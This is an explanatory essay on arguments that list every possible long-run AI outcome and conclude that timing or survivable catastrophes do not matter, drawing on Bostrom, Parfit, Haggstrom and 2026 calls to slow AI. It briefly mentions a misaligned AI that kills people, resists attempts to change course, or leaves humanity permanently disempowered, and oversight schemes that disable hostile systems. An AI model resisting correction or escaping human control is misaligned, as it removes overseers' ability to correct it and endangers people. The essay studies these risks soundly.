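# Hidden assumptions in exhaustive-outcome arguments about AI risk

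## What exhaustive-outcome arguments say

In an exhaustive-outcome argument, someone lists every way the long-run future can turn out and concludes that what happens before then does not matter. Such arguments are common in discussions of risk from artificial intelligence (AI), where they bear on whether to slow the technology down and how much to worry about disasters humanity would survive.

A simple example is the argument that the year superintelligence arrives doesn't matter. In this argument, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in practically every field, either kills us, serves us well, or is never built. If it kills us, the result is the same whether it arrives in 2030 or 2080. If it serves us well, the benefits last so long that starting fifty years later makes little difference. If nobody ever builds it, there is no arrival date.

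A list of possible end states becomes an exhaustive-outcome argument only when someone concludes that, because the list is complete, the path to those end states makes no difference. Some people draw up such lists without taking that step. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom sorts the futures that avoid an AI catastrophe into three groups: a technical obstacle stops progress before AI can overpower humanity, making AI safe turns out to be much easier than expected, or humanity halts the race and keeps it halted. Haggstrom warns that the groups do not divide the futures cleanly. In one mixed case, an obstacle delays superintelligence until 2070 and researchers use the decades to work out how to make it safe, so the date matters a great deal.

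### The terms on the list

In the three-outcome example, whether AI kills people or serves them depends mostly on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. The journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a misaligned system has goals or behavior that depart from that intention, and that this may not show until the system has more autonomy or ability. Such a system could kill people without hating them. Haggstrom quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, as saying that people are made of atoms that an AI can use for something else.

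The worst outcomes on these lists are called existential catastrophes. Most later writers use the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which covers any event that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. The term is therefore broader than extinction, and includes a future in which people survive for a million years but can never again develop beyond some miserable condition. A global disaster is a recoverable catastrophe if civilization can later regain its former prospects. Bostrom calls such disasters "endurable" and counts even a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years among them.

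Lists differ in length and in how finely they divide the possibilities. In *The Future of Humanity*, which deals with technology in general, Bostrom (2009) describes four families of futures: humanity goes extinct, civilization repeatedly collapses and rebuilds, technology levels off not far above its present level, or technology transforms the human condition altogether, which Bostrom calls posthumanity. "Nobody ever builds it", the third entry in the plain example, could belong to any of the four, since humanity might die of something else first, keep collapsing before it could build it, stop advancing, or transform itself with some other technology.

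### Comparing chances

Nobody knows which end state will occur, so people who reason from these lists usually compare policies by expected value. For each policy, they multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. A lottery ticket that has a one-in-ten chance of paying $50 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of $5.

The same calculation works for the future of humanity once someone puts numbers on it. This example uses invented numbers and ignores the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. A flourishing future is worth 100 units and extinction is worth 0. Because the flourishing future is very long, starting it ten years late reduces its value by only 0.01 units.

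| Policy (invented numbers) | Chance of flourishing | Value if humanity flourishes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80% | 100 | 80.00 |
| Wait ten years; the odds improve | 85% | 99.99 | 84.99 |
| Wait ten years; the odds stay the same | 80% | 99.99 | 79.99 |

The ten years themselves reduce expected value by less than a hundredth of a unit, while the five extra percentage points add about five units, several hundred times as much.

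### Three conclusions

People draw three easily confused conclusions from lists like these: that delay has almost no downside, that delay changes nothing, and that catastrophes that humanity survives do not matter.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) contains the best-known argument that delay sacrifices almost none of the future's potential value. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and on a deliberately low estimate, each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically cause lasts for years or decades. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since one percent of a billion years is ten million years.

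The lost time is therefore "almost nothing" only by comparison. It is enormous by any ordinary measure but matters far less than a small change in the odds of existential catastrophe. Bostrom addresses the argument chiefly to utilitarians, who want the largest total of well-being, and tells them to put reducing existential risk ahead of speed. The maxipok rule, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, amounts to the same advice. For AI policy, it means taking as long as safety requires.

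People who strongly want superintelligence can still reason this way. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They still want a halt because they see a choice between rushing ahead, which would kill everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly.

One of two arguments that delay changes nothing is that nobody can bring a delay about. Haggstrom mentions opponents of a moratorium who call it pointless because they think it is literally impossible, and he rejects their view because believing it helps make it true. In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris said humanity faced either a ruinous halt to progress or continued progress, and he saw "no brake to pull".

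On the other route, governments could impose a delay, but it would not change the odds of disaster. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that some people imagine building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. On that view, humanity faces the same odds whether it rolls the dice this year or in twenty years.

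Bostrom's related technological completion conjecture is that, as long as research does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If that is right, pausing one line of research delays a capability but does not prevent it. The conjecture does not imply that delay is futile, because it only concerns which capabilities eventually arrive. Bostrom adds that their effects may depend on the order in which they arrive and on the laws and culture in place at the time.

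The remaining conclusion is about severity. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity cannot recover, so the three-outcome example does not list a disaster that kills a hundred million people and leaves the rest to rebuild. Bostrom writes that an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would probably not cause extinction, and that groups that isolated themselves in time might survive even a pandemic that killed 95 percent of humanity. He calls a collapse of civilization from which people recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". The 2002 paper similarly describes the world wars and the Black Death as "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humanity as a whole.

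Neither work treats such events as acceptable. Bostrom warns that calling a risk endurable does not make it minor, and the later essay grants that our moral attitudes should perhaps treat both kinds of disaster as unimaginably bad. The claim is that endurable disasters barely change the total value of the whole future. In the invented numbers above, a catastrophe that set civilization back by a century without changing the final odds would reduce the value of a flourishing future from 100 to 99.9. This suggests that policy should focus on disasters from which recovery is impossible, which is compatible with either view about delay.

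### Why two of the conclusions pull apart

"It doesn't matter when superintelligence arrives" can mean either that we lose almost nothing by delaying it or that delay changes nothing. These claims support opposite policies. Suppose a legislature is about to vote on a ten-year moratorium. A member who thinks we lose almost nothing by delaying will vote for it if there is even a slight prospect of more safety. In the invented example, the moratorium is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a flourishing future from 80 percent to 80.01 percent. A member who thinks delay changes nothing will vote against it, believing that it would take money to enforce and political effort to negotiate without improving safety.

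The two members mean different things by "doesn't matter". The one who votes yes means that a late date is a small loss in itself, and thinks the extra time may do a great deal of good. The one who votes no means that the date doesn't affect the outcome. Someone who believes both that delay is a small loss and that it doesn't affect the outcome has no strong reason to care about the moratorium either way, apart from the trouble of running it. The members disagree about the two lower rows of the table, which cover the same ten years and differ only in the odds.

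### Whose lives count

How much harm a delay does also depends on whose interests are counted. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) distinguishes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal view, which also counts those of everyone who might come to exist, depending on what people now choose to do.

*Astronomical Waste* takes the impersonal view when it reasons over billions of years. Almost all the lives it counts are those of people not yet alive, so a delay of a decade barely changes the total. But a decade is a long time for people alive today. Bostrom gives a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, or some 620 million in ten years. If superintelligence could have cured what killed these people, then on the person-affecting view their deaths are a large part of the harm caused by the delay.

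Bostrom had already noticed the split in 2003. A utilitarian who counts all possible lives should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict. One who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk that they die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age while waiting. The 2026 paper takes up that second problem and works out when to launch, a question treated as irrelevant in the three-outcome example.

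### Delay as a live proposal in 2026

In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development. In 2026, the people who build AI systems began to make similar calls. On July 28, Nolan reports, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them.

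In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He expects that "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two before AI models reach critical levels of capability, and they used the time to advance alignment. Others, including the AI Futures Project, want a much longer delay. In the project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments hold superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040.

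Amodei's case for a slower pace assumes that the extra time would change the odds, which someone who thinks delay changes nothing would deny. Amodei also acknowledges that delay has a downside, since he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In November, while proposing legislation to limit the speed of AI development, he still called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because people would lose the benefits of AI.

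## The unstated premises and how each can fail

Nobody can get from a list of end states to the conclusion that the path makes no difference without assuming several other things. The three-outcome argument that the date of superintelligence is irrelevant relies on five premises:

1. The list is complete, so every possible long-run future belongs somewhere on it.
2. Its members do not overlap, so no future belongs in two places.
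3. Each end state is absorbing, meaning that a civilization that enters it never leaves.
4. The outcomes under one label are about equally valuable.
5. The odds of each end state do not depend on when or how civilization reaches it.

The three-outcome list is incomplete. A superintelligence might leave people alive and comfortable but permanently without a say in where civilization goes, which neither kills them nor, on most views, serves them well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this permanent disempowerment as one of three existential endpoints, along with human extinction and an irreversible collapse of civilization.

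Permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment can overlap, since the survivors of a collapse might also be permanently disempowered. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5 percent chance of happening and that there is a 3 percent chance of both. Adding the two chances gives 10 percent, but the chance of at least one is 7 percent, because the sum counts futures with both twice. Overlap doesn't weaken an argument that uses no probabilities, because if the path makes no difference in either kind of future, it also makes none in a future of both kinds.

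Extinction is permanent, but anyone who calls another end state permanent has to show why. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that when two societies suffer similar losses, one may be able to recover while the other cannot. They add that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will. A flourishing civilization might also fail later.

Outcomes under one label can differ enormously in value. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out a tree of outcomes for humanity with a probability at each branch. One route to doom begins when an AI whose goals match human welfare takes over. Economic growth under such an AI might cause severe climate change, for example, and the AI might resist attempts to change course. Haggstrom would not want companies to go straight ahead even if researchers had solved alignment, because he also worries about the concentration of power and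 about whether life would keep its meaning once AI could do everything for us. On the day of launch, "it serves us well" could describe the AI in all of these futures.

According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the prospects of alignment depend greatly on what people do today, including how much they invest in safety research. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that awareness that AI might overwhelm society already affects public feeling and expert debate, and may also influence decisions and eventually outcomes. If so, a widely believed forecast could itself change the odds.

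### Which conclusion needs which premise

All three conclusions (that delay sacrifices almost nothing, that delay changes nothing, and that survivable catastrophes do not matter) depend on a complete list of outcomes. They also depend on end states that last and are roughly uniform in value, because each conclusion treats the final outcome as nearly all that matters. They differ only in their premise about the odds.

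The claim that delay sacrifices almost nothing depends on the good future lasting so long that a decade hardly shortens it, not on the odds of reaching that future staying the same. If some outside event were certain to end civilization in 2130, launching a beneficial superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 would lose a tenth of the good years. Over the billions of years Bostrom considers, the loss is negligible. But people usually cite the small loss as a reason to wait, which makes sense only if waiting improves the odds.

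The view that delay changes nothing depends most on the assumption of constant odds. But one version of it, that nobody can bring about a delay, needs none of the five premises because it is a claim about politics. Whether that claim is true depends on what governments could agree on and enforce.

Anyone who dismisses survivable catastrophes must assume that the odds of reaching a given end state do not depend on how civilization gets there. They must assume, for example, that after a war that kills a billion people, the survivors would have about the same chance of a flourishing future as humanity had before, and that this future would be about as good. A poorer and more suspicious world might handle superintelligence worse, or it might be more careful. Rebuilding also takes time, so they must assume that the delay loses almost nothing.

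### The doctor and the air-raid shelter

The claim that the date doesn't matter resembles an ancient argument, which the Roman statesman Cicero presents in *On Fate* as follows. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't recover even if you call one. One or the other must be your fate, so there is no point in calling the doctor. Philosophers called this the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero notes that it works equally well without the word "fate", if we say instead that the statement "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

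The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. According to Cicero, Chrysippus distinguished simple facts from complex ones. If it is a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But it makes no sense to say that Laius will father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, or that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. These facts are complex, and fate covers the action and the result together. Similarly, a patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover with the doctor's help.

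This reply works even if the future is entirely fixed. Suppose it is already true that superintelligence will serve humanity well. That may be true only because researchers will spend fifteen years making it safe. Someone who learned of the good outcome and therefore cancelled the research would make the same mistake as the patient who sends the doctor away.

The philosopher Michael Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964) discusses a version of this argument that was popular in London during the bombing. As you set off for the shelter after the siren sounds, a fatalist tells you that either a bomb will kill you or it won't. If it will, your precautions will be ineffective, and if it won't, they are unnecessary. Some Londoners applied this to individual bombs, saying that each one either had your number on it or did not.

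Dummett grants the fatalist almost every step. If it is true that you will survive, then in a loose sense of "if" it is also true that you will survive if you take no precautions. But it does not follow that the precautions are superfluous, because they may be what saves you. In the same loose sense, "if you take no precautions, a bomb will kill you" can also be true, provided that you do take them. The fatalist needs these two statements to be incompatible, but both can be true at once.

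Reasoning by cases is sound when your choice has no effect on which case you are in. If you would rather take the train whether or not it rains tomorrow, you can book a ticket without checking the forecast, because booking does not change the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they will pass or fail, and concludes that it is better not to study. This reasoning fails because studying makes passing more likely.

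In *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, Charlow gives an example about smoking. Charlow did not want cancer but enjoyed smoking, and preferred to smoke both in futures with cancer and in futures without it. Quitting was still obviously right, because smoking makes cancer more likely. Decision theorists say such a problem lacks "act-state independence".

One remedy is to divide the cases differently. For the air raid, Bledin's *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals* replaces "you die" and "you survive" with three cases that your choice cannot affect: a large bomb falls nearby, a small one does, or none does. The large bomb kills you even in the shelter. The small one kills you only if you stay where you are. Bledin gives each case a probability of one third, survival a value of 100, death a value of -100, and the trouble of taking shelter a value of -1. Sheltering then has an expected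 value of about 32, and staying put about -33. The fatalist's two cases hide the small bomb, the only case in which sheltering affects whether you survive.

We can do the same for a ten-year moratorium on superintelligence by asking how hard alignment is, rather than whether superintelligence will kill us or serve us. Researchers might fail even with the extra ten years, succeed without them, or succeed only with them. The moratorium achieves nothing in the first two cases, but in the third it decides whether humanity survives. If we reuse the earlier invented values of 100 units for a flourishing future and 0.01 units lost to a ten-year delay, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the third case would justify the moratorium, since that chance adds about 0.1 units. A fuller analysis would include cases in which the delay itself leads to disaster, for instance because a less careful developer builds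 superintelligence first.

We also have to distinguish what a delay causes from what it indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it doesn't cause the next result. A world whose governments agree on a ten-year moratorium is probably well governed, and might have good odds even without one. To decide whether the moratorium is worth having, we need to know how much it would improve those odds.

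### A chain with two exits

A small model with invented numbers shows what "the odds do not depend on the date" requires. Each year, starting now, civilization has a 4 percent chance of entering a good end state and a 1 percent chance of entering ruin. Otherwise it stays where it is and faces the same chances the next year. Once civilization enters either end state, it never leaves, which makes the model an absorbing Markov chain.

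Let *p* be the chance that civilization eventually reaches the good end state. It has a 4 percent chance of getting there this year and a 95 percent chance of being where it started a year from now, with the same chance *p* ahead of it. So *p* = 0.04 + 0.95*p*, which gives *p* = 0.04/0.05, or 80 percent. This matches the yearly odds, since the good end state is four times as likely as the bad one in any year the wait ends. The average wait is one divided by the combined yearly chance of 0.05, which is 20 years.

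Policies can change either yearly chance or both:

| Yearly chances (invented) | Chance of the good end state | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4% good, 1% ruin | 80% | 20 years |
| 2% good, 0.5% ruin | 80% | 40 years |
| 2% good, 1% ruin | 67% | 33 years |
| 4% good, 0.5% ruin | 89% | 22 years |

Halving both chances doubles the wait and leaves the final odds at 80 percent. People who think delay changes nothing have this case in mind. Even then, the longer wait matters on a person-affecting view.

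Halving only the chance of a good end state lowers the odds to 67 percent. That could happen if a law slowed careful developers while reckless ones carried on abroad. Halving only the chance of ruin raises the odds to 89 percent. Supporters of a slowdown usually expect it to reduce both chances, but to reduce the chance of ruin more. If it halved the chance of a good end state and cut the chance of ruin by three quarters, the average wait would be 44 years and the odds would again be 89 percent. So an average wait of about 40 years is compatible with odds of either 80 or 89 percent. A delay has no effect on the odds only if it leaves the ratio between the two chances unchanged.

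A temporary pause works the same way. If both chances fell to zero for ten years and then returned to 4 and 1 percent, the final odds would still be 80 percent. If war or disease still carried a 0.5 percent chance of ruin each year of the pause, the odds would fall to about 76 percent.

The model also has the premises built into it. It has only two exits, and adding a third, a 1 percent yearly chance that humanity gives up superintelligence forever, lowers the good end state's share from 80 to 67 percent even though the original two chances stay the same. The yearly chances also never change, so nothing researchers learn in the first thirty years makes the thirty-first any safer. Anyone who cites the 80 percent as proof that timing is irrelevant is therefore assuming the conclusion. If the risk falls as people learn, waiting may change the ratio by itself.

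### Lists that their makers leave open

Several writers who list possible AI futures say that their lists are incomplete or that the entries overlap. Haggstrom concedes that a technical obstacle, easy alignment and a deliberate halt are not the only ways to avoid an AI catastrophe, since a pandemic or some other disaster might wipe out civilization before AI can. He also describes a mixed case in which developers could overcome either a technical obstacle or burdensome safety regulations alone, but give up when they face both.

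Haggstrom calls the list a simplified first pass, and it is useful as one. He uses it to argue that people who oppose a halt must be counting on a technical obstacle or on easy alignment, and asks them how likely they think these are. This argument works only if the list has no important gaps, and it may have one. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) includes a story called oversight, in which extremely powerful AI systems exist and some may want to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. An opponent of a halt might be counting on that. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that anyone could make oversight reliable enough, but that is a separate argument, which the opponent would have to answer.

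In their other three stories, which closely match Haggstrom's, science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, or the systems' goals keep them from destroying us. Cappelen and colleagues call these four the main paths to survival and don't claim that they are the only ones. They note that two of the stories can overlap, since humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway. To avoid counting such a future twice, they take the stories in order and estimate how likely each is to save us if the earlier ones fail. They compare this to being stranded on a desert island when either of two companies might send a boat. To work out your chance of rescue, you need to know how likely the second company is to send one if the first doesn't. With an invented 40 percent chance at each of the four steps, humanity would survive with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 percent.

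Ordering the categories prevents double counting, but it can mislead anyone who reads the categories as causes. A future with both a scientific barrier and a ban counts only as a barrier future. A low figure for bans might therefore mean only that barriers came earlier on the list.

Sienicki and Sienicki draw a diagram in which AI leads to recoverable disruption, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment or extinction, and they describe it as "neither a deterministic implication nor an exhaustive partition". It has no branch in which things go well. Their probability calculation, however, does need to cover every existential outcome. They multiply the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe by the chance that it leads to one of the last three outcomes, then add the chance of reaching one of those outcomes without such a catastrophe, for example through a gradual loss of human control.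 In an invented example, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 10 percent chance that it proves permanent give 2 percent. If the chance of reaching one of those outcomes by another route is 5 percent, the total is 7 percent, so leaving out the other route would miss most of the risk.

A list can be made complete by including an entry that covers everything the others do not. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify events in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. They use five categories: killings intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI, and unintentional killings. Every event fits at least one category, and they avoid overlaps by assigning it to the first that matches.

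The "unintentional" category makes the list complete because it covers every cause of death that nobody intended. In Critch and Tsimerman's example, machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and most of the remaining humans starve. An accident with a runaway experiment would go in the same category, although preventing it would take entirely different measures. The list is also complete only for killings, because they leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates.

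In an exhaustive-outcome argument, broad categories make it easier to cover every outcome but harder to give each category a single value. "Nobody ever builds superintelligence", for example, covers both a civilization that bans the technology and thrives for a million years and one that a pandemic wipes out in 2035, so no single value fits. Splitting the category into narrower outcomes allows more accurate values, but whoever makes the argument then has to show that the narrower list leaves nothing out.

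## The view that only the odds of the final outcome matter

Bostrom argues that people who want to do the most good for humanity as a whole should worry mainly about the probability of an existential catastrophe, and much less about when a good future begins or how many disasters humanity survives on the way there.

### A war that kills 99 percent

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit says most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he believes the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

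With about 8 billion people alive today, a war that killed 99% of them would kill about 7.9 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 80 million more. But the second war would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Parfit points out that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If civilization's whole possible history were scaled down to a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

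Parfit expects two very different groups to agree that extinction would be extremely bad. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about science, art and progress towards a just world. For them, extinction would prevent the highest achievements of these kinds, which would come in future centuries.

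In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom quoted this comparison and estimated the loss. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives (ten million billion), even if no one ever leaves Earth. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in 100 million, therefore saves 100 million lives in expectation.

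On this scale, past disasters look small. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even the worst of them had not significantly affected the total amount of human happiness or suffering, or determined the long-term fate of the species. The 2013 paper includes a graph of world population over the previous century, on which the Spanish flu, the Holocaust and both world wars barely show. A population graph can show that these events were small relative to the total population, but not whether they changed humanity's long-term future.

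Parfit's ranking also depends on what happens to the survivors. Suppose that peace would certainly lead to a full future and that the survivors of the 99 percent war would have a 90 percent chance of regaining it. Leaving aside the immediate deaths, that war would reduce the expected value of the future by a tenth, and killing the survivors as well would eliminate the other nine tenths. Parfit would then be right that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war. If the survivors' chance were 50 percent, the two differences would be equal, and if it were lower, the difference between peace and the 99 percent war would be greater, as most people believe.

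Even with a 90 percent chance of recovery, the war would not be a minor event, since a 10 percent chance of losing the future is an expected loss of 10¹⁵ lives. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but that makes rebuilding permanently impossible, though this judgment depends on evidence about recovery. He also accepts that large disasters can change the odds. According to the 2013 paper, saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more because it could raise or lower existential risk than because of the direct benefit to those people.

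### The price of a delay

*Astronomical Waste* begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses some thirty trillion lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom cautiously gives the figure as more than ten trillion. If future people could exist as computer programs, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second. These estimates seem to give a utilitarian an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

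But humanity might never settle the supercluster, and a small reduction in that risk outweighs a very long delay. Suppose that the future lasts a billion years, that each year is equally valuable, and that humanity has an 80 percent chance of reaching it. The expected value is then 800 million good years. Raising the chance to 81 percent adds 10 million. At 81 percent, each year of delay subtracts 0.81 good years from the expected value, so a delay of about 12.3 million years would cancel the gain.

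If galaxies lasted one billion years, raising the chance from 50 to 51 percent would be worth a delay of 19.6 million years, and raising it from 99 to 100 percent would be worth exactly 10 million. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" holds whatever the starting chance.

In the 80 percent example, a ten-year delay is justified if it improves the odds by more than about eight in a billion. If the future lasted only a thousand years, an improvement of one percentage point would justify only about 12 years of delay.

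### What has to be valuable

Bostrom's calculation requires several ethical assumptions. Future lives must usually be worth living, and their value must add up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. A life must count equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. People must compare policies by expected value, even when the changes in probability are tiny. Bostrom acknowledges in the 2013 paper that extremely small chances and infinite values raise unresolved problems for such theories.

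Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. For instance, someone who values diversity might think each additional life adds less value than the one before. Bostrom replies that the loss from delay is still enormous as long as a significant part of what they value keeps adding up. He says the same of people who give somewhat less weight to later benefits.

The comparison between delay and risk is more sensitive to such discounting. If we count each year's value as 1 percent less than the previous year's, starting a very long future ten years late loses nearly 10 percent of its value. To make up for that, the delay would have to raise the chance of a good future from 80 percent to about 88 percent, whereas without discounting an increase of eight in a billion would be enough. Bostrom's conclusion that a decade's delay loses almost no value therefore doesn't hold if we discount the future at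 even 1 percent a year.

Many people who count only those already alive can't hold this view either. *Astronomical Waste* estimates that sudden extinction would shorten those lives by an average of 40 years, a disaster comparable to poverty or disease rather than one that outweighs everything else. If some of the people now alive could live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, they would have much more to lose, both from extinction and from a delay that lasted past their deaths.

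### Four families of futures

The view that only the odds of the final outcome matter assumes that there will be a final outcome. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom gives reasons to expect that civilization will not stay near its present condition forever. He groups possible futures into four families and thinks that two of them, recurrent collapse and plateau, become less likely the further ahead we look.

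Recurrent collapse needs a peculiar cause. It must be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization but never strong enough to kill everyone, and no civilization can learn from its predecessors how to prevent it.

A plateau is also hard to explain. Bostrom sees no physical law that would stop technology from advancing far beyond its present level. If further progress only required many difficult steps, humanity could complete them given enough time. People might choose to stop, but for tens of thousands of years they would have to keep every country and underground group from resuming the research. He does think a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses, because a very stable government with extensive surveillance might preserve it.

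That leaves extinction and posthumanity. Posthumanity might involve a vastly larger population, far longer lives or control over what people perceive. These families describe how far technology has advanced, not how good life is. In one of Bostrom's later examples, unconscious machines replace biological minds, leaving a rich and capable civilization with nobody to enjoy it. Its technology would make it posthuman, but the 2013 paper classes such a future as an existential catastrophe.

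Bostrom's argument against endless collapse and recovery is mathematical. If every cycle has some chance of ending in either extinction or posthumanity, the pattern will eventually end with probability one, unless that chance approaches zero fast enough. Three invented cases, each with a 1 percent chance of leaving the pattern in the first year, show what "fast enough" means.

| Yearly chance of leaving (invented) | Still cycling after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | Forever |
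|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| Shrinks slowly: 1 in 100, 1 in 101, 1 in 102 ... | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Halves each year: 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% ... | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

When the chance stays at 1 percent, the probability of still cycling after *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, which soon becomes negligible. When the chance shrinks slowly, that probability is 99/(99 + *n*), which approaches zero much more slowly. When the chance halves each year, the yearly chances add up to only 2 percent, so the pattern will probably never end. In general, escape is certain if the yearly chances add up to infinity.

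There is no obvious reason for the chance to shrink so quickly. Each civilization might use up fuel and metals that the next one needed, but that would make posthumanity harder to reach without protecting anyone from extinction. Even if escape is certain, it can take a very long time. If the chance were one in a million every year, it would take almost 700,000 years for escape to become more likely than not. The argument also doesn't establish whether the escape will be into extinction or posthumanity.

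### Whether posthumanity would last

Bostrom concedes that a posthuman civilization could later revert to a human condition, whereas extinction is permanent. He suggests that the yearly chance of reverting would fall over time, as superintelligent planning and settlements in many solar systems made civilization safer.

If a posthuman civilization had a 1 percent chance of reverting each year, it would eventually revert. It can last forever only if that chance shrinks fast enough. Bostrom's picture of the long run therefore requires the chance of leaving that state to shrink quickly for a posthuman civilization, but not for one that keeps collapsing. If neither chance shrank, civilization could rise and fall many times, but any steady risk of extinction would eventually end it.

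In the 2013 paper, Bostrom considers a civilization that reaches advanced technology with good prospects and then permanently ruins them. He thinks this may be unlikely, partly because few dangerous technologies would be left to discover. He suggests that the main threat might be hostile aliens or, if we live in a computer simulation, whoever runs it. He adds that people today can do nothing about such a failure except give that civilization the best possible start.

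The estimate of 10¹⁶ lives also depends on later risks being low, because it assumes that surviving the present danger secures the next billion years. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such estimates are too high. He starts with how they treat cumulative risk, the danger that builds up over many centuries.

Suppose that every century carries a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe, the top of the range that Bostrom calls typical of estimates for this century. Civilization could then expect to last about five centuries rather than ten million. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth roughly five good years, so it would not justify a ten-year delay. Someone who thinks the risk is high now and will stay high therefore has much less reason to accept Bostrom's view than someone who expects it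 to fall sharply after a dangerous period.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom first stated the maxipok rule in 2002 and repeated it in 2013. The name is short for maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", which is one without an existential catastrophe. The rule applies when someone acts out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, so it doesn't require a parent to neglect a child for the sake of the distant future.

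He says that maxipok is at best a rule of thumb, because there are other moral aims than preventing existential catastrophe. It is meant to help people set priorities, since he argues that altruism is scarce and that people waste much of it on projects that feel good but achieve little. The rule does not account for how good an OK outcome is, and Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that it therefore depends largely on futures being either very good or very bad.

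Bostrom distinguishes maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can eliminate the risk of extinction, so the worst case is always imminent extinction. Maximin therefore implies that everyone should enjoy the present as if humanity had no future.

Maxipok can favor either hastening or delaying superintelligence, depending on what someone believes about the risks. In 2002, Bostrom thought that getting superintelligence early was desirable, because people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help them manage other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Someone who thinks that more time would make superintelligence safer can use the same rule to argue for a delay.

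The rule also doesn't support stopping forever, because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive. He compares humanity to a rocket in midair. It could hover for a while by burning just enough fuel to stay in place, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. For AI policy, this means that a pause has to lead to a safer situation, not merely prolong the present one.

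### When a later start costs nothing

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks what would happen if everything in civilization, from science to moral norms, moved ahead by a year. The answer depends on how humanity ends. An asteroid or the death of the sun would come on a fixed date, however advanced civilization was. But if humanity ends by discovering a deadly technology, faster progress also brings the end closer.

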